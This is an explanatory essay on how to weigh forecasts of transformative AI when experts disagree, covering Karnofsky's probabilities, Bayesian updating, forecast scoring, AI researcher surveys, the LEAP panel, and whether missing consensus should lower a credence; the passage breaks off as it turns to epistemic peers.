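# Skepticism About Forecasts of Transformative AI When Experts Do Not Agree

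## The forecasts, and what it can mean to doubt them

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that had spent several years on technical reports about the question, partly to decide where to give money. He conceded that his numbers lacked the kind of robust expert consensus that supports the need to act on climate change. But he did not think they contradicted a consensus either, because no field of experts studied the question.

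Karnofsky also wrote out the reply he expected from most readers, which was that the whole thing is too wild. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and the skeptic he imagined answers that people who believe such things about their own time are usually deluding themselves. The skeptic adds that outsiders cannot check the arguments and have no reason to trust their own judgment on them. The circle of people who discuss the arguments is small, homogeneous and insular, in the skeptic's view, and its charts and numbers may only decorate a story that clever people enjoy telling about themselves. The skeptic therefore says to "call me back" when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized one another's work and come to agree. Karnofsky had some sympathy with all of this except the demand to wait.

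### What counts as transformative

The term is older than the 2021 forecast. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as momentous as the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. Because that leaves a great deal to judgment, he described three kinds of system that would probably qualify:

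- AI that can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centered on AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition

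A system could meet one of these descriptions without consciousness or many human abilities. This makes transformative AI a looser standard than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone used in many surveys of AI researchers. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that sped up a few important sciences might transform the world long before HLMI is reached.

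It is easy to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In a later note on the term, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The abstract of *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* calls the term poorly defined and notes that some people use it for smaller changes, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Two people can therefore argue over "10% by 2036" while picturing quite different events, and someone with electricity in mind might find 10% far too low.

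Karnofsky's numbers summarize several separate estimates. One came from a survey of AI researchers about HLMI. Another, the "biological anchors" method, estimates how much it would cost to train a model the size of a human brain to do the most difficult work people can do, and when somebody could afford that. A third, "semi-informative priors", uses only how long people had tried to build transformative AI, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded.

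| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's overall view | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The estimate built on almost no information about AI gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2036, close to Karnofsky's lower bound of 10%. Someone who accepts 8% has little reason to find 10% outrageous. The forecasts differ much more by 2100, when the first estimate is 20% and Karnofsky's is two thirds.

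Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which some level of AI arrives. Karnofsky's timeline puts the probability that transformative AI arrives between 2036 and 2060 at up to 40%, and between 2060 and 2100 at about 17%, which leaves about a third for later dates or never. He thought it would probably not arrive by 2036, but even the chance he gave it was once a daring claim. He had already given "at least 10%" for the next 20 years in 2016, and Helen Toner recalled in the first post of her Substack newsletter that he needed 8,500 words to justify it.

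### What a probability asserts, and how to score it

A person who says "10%" reports a credence, or degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences with betting: someone whose credence in a claim is 0.1 should find it acceptable to pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. This rule is simplified, since people who dislike gambling may reasonably turn down a good price. But it shows that 10% is a definite commitment, different from 1%, 40% or "maybe".

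A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If someone gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, its absence at the end of that year is the outcome they thought 90% likely. Its arrival in 2034 wouldn't refute the forecast either, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

Many forecasts can be judged together. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* explains that a forecaster is well calibrated when the statements they make with 30% confidence turn out true about 30% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A person can be well calibrated about rain just by quoting its average frequency every morning. The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling the rainy days from the dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the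 event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events and one of them happens. Nine forecasts score 0.01 and one scores 0.81, for an average of 0.090. A second forecaster who gave 1% to each event averages 0.098. The second forecaster underestimated how often such events happen by a factor of ten, but the averages differ by only 0.008. It therefore takes many forecasts of unlikely events to show that 10% was the better estimate.

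Karnofsky's organization, Open Philanthropy, has scored its own predictions in this way. In 2022 it reported on 2,850 predictions by its staff, of which 743 had come due. The staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that they were overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90% or more, and their Brier score was 0.217. This is some evidence that the staff are careful with probabilities, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of transformative AI, because all 743 predictions resolved within a few years.

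Forecasters are hard to evaluate when the events they forecast are rare, as presidential elections are. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue that there are too few elections to establish whether anyone forecasts them well. In *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, Berry (2024) argues instead that various statistical methods can do this in reasonable time, and that forecasts that have survived many election cycles are probably informative. But even Berry's view relies on repeated elections, and transformative AI will arrive only once, if it arrives at all. People may also struggle to agree on whether it has arrived, because the definition is loose and long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, as Muehlhauser (2019) found of older exercises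 in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

### How evidence should move a credence

With no track record to go on, the argument has to be about evidence. The standard tool is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

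new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A likelihood ratio of 3 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, which raises a credence from 10% to 25%.

The same evidence moves a person who started at 1% only to about 3%. These two people may interpret every fact the same way and still end up far apart because they started far apart. Others disagree about the evidence itself. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes a much-discussed graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes a critic named Witkin, who was asked how far the graph should change anyone's views. Witkin answered that "the proper update is zero", which means a likelihood ratio of 1.

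The rule also shows how strongly the outcome by 2036 would support each side. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by then, and a skeptic gives it 1%. If it arrives, the outcome favors the forecaster by 10 to 1. If it does not, the outcome favors the skeptic by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90), which is weak evidence.

### Four things a skeptic may mean

People who doubt Karnofsky's forecast may mean that the probability is lower, that the forecaster does not deserve their trust, that nobody should give a number, or that the number does not justify action. The reply he wrote for the skeptic combines all four. Calling the forecast "too wild" disputes the probability, and the suggestions of self-delusion and an insular circle question the forecaster. An outsider who cannot assess the arguments has a reason to withhold a number, and "call me back" is about what to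 do in the meantime.

**The probability is lower.** A doubter of this kind accepts the forecaster's question but gives a lower probability, and evidence can bear directly on the disagreement. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky addressed the economist Tyler Cowen as someone who thought transformative AI was a remote possibility. The range of opinion has since shifted. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts the forecasts of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whom it uses as the example of long timelines. In early 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The milestones differ, but 2045 is 15 years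 earlier than the date by which Karnofsky, in 2021, gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving.

**The forecaster does not deserve trust.** Karnofsky himself supplied much of the evidence for this complaint. In 2016 he based his view on many undocumented conversations, and named as his main technical advisors three researchers, including Amodei, who were close friends and, he said, not a representative sample. In 2021 he disclosed that many of the reports he relied on came from his own organization. He now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. But if he would have published the same number whatever the truth was, his publishing it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so listeners should keep the credence they had before, not lower it.

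A skeptic can hold that **nobody should give a number**. Karnofsky came close to this position in 2016, when he wrote that there was no solid basis for an estimate and that trying to make one might be entirely futile. He then made one anyway. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the probability at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. He defended this by distinguishing a probability reached after long investigation from one offered only to avoid seeming overconfident, and he granted that failing to prove a probability very low does not make it reasonably high. A critic can accept that distinction and still think his 10% is the second kind of estimate. But a critic who rejects all numbers cannot also say that 10% is too high, because that claim requires a number too.

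**A probability alone does not justify action.** The decision also depends on what is at stake, what the available measures would achieve and what else the money could buy. Karnofsky thought it right to act as though the chance were at least 10%, citing his organization's policy of "hits-based giving", which favors projects with a very large possible payoff even when they are unlikely to succeed. A government department or a family with savings may have no such policy.

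A person can hold one of these doubts without the others. For example, a charitable foundation's board might read a memo that gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2036 and requests a grant for research on the risks. All four board members are skeptics, each in a different way, and the grant passes by three votes to one. The economist considers the memo's author honest and capable and accepts putting numbers on such things, but she thinks the chance is 3%. She votes for the grant because 3% is enough for her. The lawyer gives the memo no weight because its author has a financial interest in AI, but she votes yes because she had worked out 10% for herself the month before. The statistician respects the author but believes that no data could support 10%, 1% or any other figure. He votes yes because he would pay to prepare for a danger whose odds he cannot state. The treasurer accepts the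 author, the method and the 10%, but votes no because he thinks the research would make no difference.

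## What a robust expert consensus is, and what experts say in 2026

The skeptic who says "call me back" is waiting for hundreds or thousands of experts to criticize one another's work and come to agree. That is several conditions at once, and a field can meet some of them without the others. A robust expert consensus needs:

- relevant expertise: the members' training and work bear on the question they are answering
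- size: there are too many members for a few strong personalities to settle the matter
- independence: members form their views separately, and their incomes and friendships do not depend on the answer
- engagement: members have worked on the question for some time, which takes more than filling in a form
- mutual criticism: members look for mistakes in one another's work and publish what they find
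- agreement: after all of this, most members give similar answers

Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they formed their views independently. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks an expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. If three experts endorse it independently, the odds rise to 27 to 9, or 75%. If all three rely on the same colleague's report, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%, because the second and third endorsements add no new evidence.

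Climate science meets all six conditions on its central claim, that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet. Thousands of physicists, chemists and oceanographers have made careers of the subject. Research groups in many countries build rival climate models and run the same experiments on them to compare the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, invites outside experts and governments to comment on its drafts. But climate scientists agree much less about how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause. A consensus about AI could also leave much unsettled. Karnofsky's claim that transformative AI has a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 sets only a lower bound on the probability, so someone who expects it in 2032 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both accept the claim.

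### Why no profession owns the question

Karnofsky listed the questions behind his forecast next to the fields that study them, and no single job or degree covers them all. Comparing AI models with human brains takes knowledge of AI and neuroscience, and comparing them with animals takes ethology, the study of animal behavior. Whether the world economy might grow explosively is a question for growth economists and economic historians, and past AI hype is a subject for historians. The semi-informative priors draw on philosophy and probability.

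Karnofsky did find specialists to review parts of the question. Machine learning researchers reviewed the biological anchors report, economists reviewed a report on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed the semi-informative priors report. Some reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, though Karnofsky saw no report contradict a clear consensus. The reports received real scrutiny, but a neuroscientist who accepts an estimate of the brain's computing power has not endorsed a date for transformative AI.

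Karnofsky was not even sure that forecasting transformative AI suits an academic field. It seemed to him closer to the work of election modelers and traders. Political scientists study how governments and citizens interact, and they mostly leave predicting election winners to modelers such as FiveThirtyEight. Economists study why recessions happen, while traders bet on whether a price will rise. But he granted that climate science is an academic field that puts a lot of effort into forecasting.

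Karnofsky thought that relying on AI researchers alone to forecast transformative AI would be like asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. An engineer can design a better solar panel without knowing how many the world will buy. The comparison is fair about skills, but it understates what AI companies know, because they have a control over key data that oil companies lack over temperature records. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research belong to the companies that build it.

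Skill at forecasting is another kind of relevant expertise. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions, but few of them know AI well. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each kind of expertise deserves, and different weights can lead to different answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

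### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who led all four surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues took part in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The group analyzed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

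In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date had barely changed by the 2022 survey, when it was 2059, but it then dropped to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The wait until the 50% date fell from 45 years to 18 over those eight years.

AI Impacts also asks when the "full automation of labor" will be possible, meaning that people could build machines to do any given job better than human workers and for less money. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares this definition with that of HLMI. The two are close, but HLMI covers every task rather than every occupation. The dates below come from Portfolio and from Sarma and colleagues.

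| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The researchers put full automation 56 years later than HLMI. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so it seems that machines that can do every task can do every occupation too, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the different definitions and wordings may explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question asks only when machines could be built. Perhaps many respondents pictured surgeons and judges losing their jobs, and estimated when that would happen instead.

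AI researchers gave dates half a century apart for two descriptions of nearly the same event, which would not happen if they had settled beliefs as a group about when machines will outdo people at all work. The gap does not show that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because only a minority of respondents in the survey Karnofsky used received the wording that produced the later dates.

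The framing of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within a given number of years. Adamczewski's tables for 2023 show that the median respondent in the first half put the 50% point 20 years away. In the other half, the median probability was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. This 20-year difference is about as large as the change in the date between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

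The trend across surveys deserves more trust than any single date. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the questions from the 2016 survey, and the 2023 survey kept them mostly identical. Odd wording that pushes every answer later by the same amount can't explain a change between surveys. A change in who replies could explain one, but the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier in each round.

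Respondents also disagree more than a combined date shows. Adamczewski merged the two questions from 2023 and looked at the chance of full automation, of tasks or occupations, by 2048. The middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents gave less than 1%. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many answers were near 0% and many others were near 100%. Transformative AI is an easier standard to meet, so someone in the lowest quarter might still accept Karnofsky's 10% by 2036. But these answers show little agreement even on a lower bound.

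Many respondents had probably not thought about the question for long. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, noted that the survey's preprint stressed how few of them had considered AI's long-term effects at length. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios were vague about what the imagined AI could do and when. The December 2024 survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

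### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) deals with some of these problems. It surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute published the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

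Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use loosely for AI with human-level abilities in all areas, is unusually exact. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

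Panelists then estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Without the assumption, these dates would be later. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people, but it puts the overall 50% date between 2050 and 2065. Karnofsky's 50% date for transformative AI, 2060, is in the same range.

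In another LEAP question, which comes closer to transformative AI itself, panelists spread their probabilities over a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity ranks at level 8 on this scale, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For AI's impact by 2040, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture, compared with 31.5% among superforecasters. Both groups are well above Karnofsky's 10%, although his date is four years earlier and a few very confident people can raise an average. The panelists also seem to think agriculture-sized change by 2040 is more likely than AGI by 2039. They may think that AI can transform the world before it meets LEAP's strict definition of AGI, or they may never have compared their two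 answers.

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid courses for AI up to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest match to reality. The institute first reported the average answers, including 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, as the probabilities of the scenarios. Critics, including the pseudonymous writer titotal, objected that the share of a panel who will choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is right. According to an update to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the point and wrote instead that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

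The predicted share can differ greatly from the panelist's probability. Suppose a panelist gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance, thinks 90% of the panel would recognize it if it came, and expects 16% to choose "rapid" even if it did not. The panelist should then predict a share of 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 23%. Reading that share as a probability would more than double the panelist's actual estimate. The two numbers are sure to match only if the panel would be unanimous whatever happened.

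The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because respondents estimate the probability of a definite event, a majority verdict by the panel. But the resulting date is when most panelists will be convinced, and AGI could arrive some years earlier.

### What remains once people define their terms

Definitions account for part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

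On Metaculus, where members of the public make forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting platforms need criteria that somebody can check, so Metaculus uses a narrower target than expert surveys do. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier than those in the surveys.

In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% of all respondents said that reaching AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI needs such a breakthrough and that it is already here or will arrive within five years. The poll is small, but it suggests that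 people who share a definition may still apply it differently.

Other disagreements remain however the terms are defined. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and they trace much of this to three disputes.

On capability, experts disagree about whether larger and moderately improved versions of today's systems can reach AGI. Those who think so point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power and data have grown by several orders of magnitude. Skeptics such as Turing Award winner Yann LeCun reply that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, and that more scale will not fix either problem. The most useful evidence would be whether the next, far more expensive systems can handle kinds of problems unlike those in their training.

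People who agree about AI's capabilities may still disagree about diffusion, or how quickly AGI would change the economy. Regulation, liability, the time it takes to reorganize companies and the need for physical machinery could slow that change. The counterargument is that, unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable AI system could help solve the problems of its own adoption.

The dispute over takeoff is about what happens when AI does much of the work of AI research. Each improvement might speed up the next, until years of progress happen in months. Or shortages of hardware and data might slow progress, or new ideas might become harder to find.

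Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may be "pre-paradigmatic", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a field without shared standards for what counts as evidence. That may be too gloomy, because on takeoff, at least, the two sides would probably accept much of the same evidence, such as internal records of how fast research is going, if they could see it. Their review is also more a survey of existing arguments than a new expert judgment. Language models wrote most of its text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.

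Experts' views differ partly by where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about when it might happen, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. People inside the companies may know more, or people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to work there. Interviews with 25 people are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

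### Insiders disagree too

Private information probably does not explain the whole divide, because even people at the leading companies report different things about whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

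According to the news site Decrypt, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's position may be shifting. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

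Heavy use of AI in research does not settle whether progress is speeding up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects the companies' own figures: Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure the work that goes into research, and progress could still stay at its old pace if each advance now takes more work or if researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic and Google may also be measuring different things, or Anthropic may really be accelerating faster. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while the best evidence stays private.

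### Which conditions experts meet

Today's group of experts is large enough for a robust consensus only if it includes everyone who answers a survey. Thousands of AI researchers have given dates in surveys, but Sarma and colleagues describe the modeling of AGI timelines as a young field with few independent models and few modelers. Adding respondents from other professions would not necessarily bring agreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, foreign policy experts disagreed on almost everything about AI in 2035, except that governments are failing to keep up.

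The relevant expertise is scattered, and nobody has shown how to combine it. Experts engage with the subject more than they did in 2021, because LEAP's members return to it every month, but the largest surveys still rely on people who may have thought about it for only a few minutes.

Independence is the requirement for a robust consensus that expert opinion meets least well. Mother Jones describes the groups most worried about extreme risks from AI as a small world. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR needs Anthropic's permission to study the company, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's. These ties mean that several of the best-informed opinions are not independent of each other, though they don't make the conclusions wrong.

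Mutual criticism has begun. Outsiders prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to correct its LEAP results, and the biological anchors report received thoughtful critiques of its main assumptions. But Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for errors in their code or test them under other assumptions. Outsiders cannot check METR's findings at Anthropic in these ways without the redacted evidence.

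Experts do not agree on dates, but they agree much more that the dates have moved earlier, and most of LEAP's panelists expect AGI this century. Sarma and colleagues are encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models all moved in the same direction, and treat these as independent methods, but they are less independent than they look. The sharpest fall in AI Impacts' HLMI date came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers, the people betting on prediction markets and the modelers had all seen the same product, and many of them had read one another's forecasts.

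## What missing consensus says about whether a forecast is true

Experts have no robust consensus on when transformative AI will arrive, and many people conclude from this that the forecasts are probably wrong. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. No robust expert consensus backs the forecast.
2. Outsiders cannot assess the arguments for the forecast themselves.
3. Extraordinary claims without such backing are usually false.
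4. Outsiders should therefore give the forecast little credence.

There is no expert consensus on any particular date for AGI, although most of LEAP's panelists expect it before 2100. Even if claims without expert consensus are usually false, that doesn't justify a very low probability. If nine in ten of them are false, one in ten is true, and 10% is the lower bound Karnofsky gave for 2036. To justify 1%, a skeptic needs a class of claims in which 99 out of 100 are false.

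Failed forecasts are easy to find. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. But such examples do not show how often forecasts fail, and every idea that scientists now accept lacked a consensus when it was new. Karnofsky wrote that if people ignored every hypothesis without a robust consensus, he was not sure how a true one could ever become accepted.

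### How far silence should lower a credence

How much a missing consensus should lower someone's credence in a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio. For example, a listener might give a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving by 2036 before considering what experts think.

If no field studies the question, experts will probably be silent whether or not transformative AI is coming. A listener who gives the claim a 10% chance might put the probability of silence at 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, because people in neighboring fields might notice something if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, so the silence lowers the listener's credence to about 9%.

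If a claim were true, a mature field that had studied the question for decades would probably have recognized it. The chance that the field has not endorsed the claim might be 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.32, and the lack of endorsement lowers a credence of 10% to about 3.4%.

A field that has not endorsed a claim may be undecided, or its members may agree that the claim is false. Suppose a true claim has a 0.3 chance of not being endorsed, made up of a 0.25 chance that the field is undecided and a 0.05 chance that it rejects the claim. For a false claim, suppose the chance is 0.95, made up of a 0.35 chance that the field is undecided and a 0.60 chance that it rejects the claim.

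| What the listener learns | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No field exists, and experts are silent | 0.80 | 0.90 | 9.0% |
| A mature field has not endorsed the claim | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.4% |
| A mature field is undecided | 0.25 | 0.35 | 7.4% |
| A mature field agrees that the claim is false | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.9% |

The inputs are invented, but any similar ones would give the same pattern. An undecided field lowers the credence only a little more than having no field at all, while a consensus against the claim lowers it to below 1%. Someone who treats a lack of consensus as expert rejection of the claim ends up with a credence about ten times too low.

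A young field now exists, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes "immense disagreement" among AI scientists. Many of them still give probabilities well above 10%, and anyone who lowers their credence in a forecast because experts disagree should also take those probabilities into account.

Karnofsky chose his 10% knowing that no expert consensus supported it. Someone who adopts his number and then lowers it because experts have not agreed may be counting the lack of consensus twice. The calculations above assume a listener who reached 10% without considering experts at all.

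### What an outsider can check

Outsiders do have trouble assessing the arguments. Experts' training gives them such an advantage that a novice has little hope of settling a dispute between them by studying the issue, according to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. But a novice may still be able to judge the experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out which witness was there and whose eyesight is good. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts:

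- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- other experts' opinions of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices who cannot follow an argument can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more. But he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that the expert is a practiced debater.

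Counting heads is riskier, because experts often rely on one another. Goldman measures the effect by splitting the likelihood ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both endorse a claim:

ratio for X and Y together = ratio for X alone × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

Suppose X's endorsement raises a listener's credence from 10% to 25%, and Y then agrees with X. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the credence stays at 25%, even though Y sometimes disagrees with X. If Y instead checks X's reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when X is right but only 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement is 1.5 times as likely when X is right, so the credence rises to 33%.

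In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. The principle needs care because a person's choice of whom to follow can be informative. If an engineer repeats a colleague's forecast after watching that colleague be right for ten years, that is some evidence of the colleague's reliability. The number of skeptics needs the same scrutiny as the number of believers.

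Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A novice can therefore recognize an expert by checking old predictions, without learning any astronomy. This works less well for AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI. Novices can look up who was right about AI over the last few years, but they have to assume the same people will be right about the next few decades.

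Fisher and Severini doubt that outsiders are so far behind the experts. They argue that people who disagree about whether AGI would transform society mostly disagree about history and philosophy: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological change usually takes. They want a broader definition of expertise. A historian may well understand better than a programmer how slowly factories and offices reorganize. But the timeline also depends on whether the next generation of AI can do original research, and knowing the history of technology won't help much in judging that.

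### When equally good judges disagree

AI experts also have to decide what to do when someone equally well informed gives a very different forecast. Philosophers call that person an epistemic peer, meaning someone with equally good evidence and judgment on the question.

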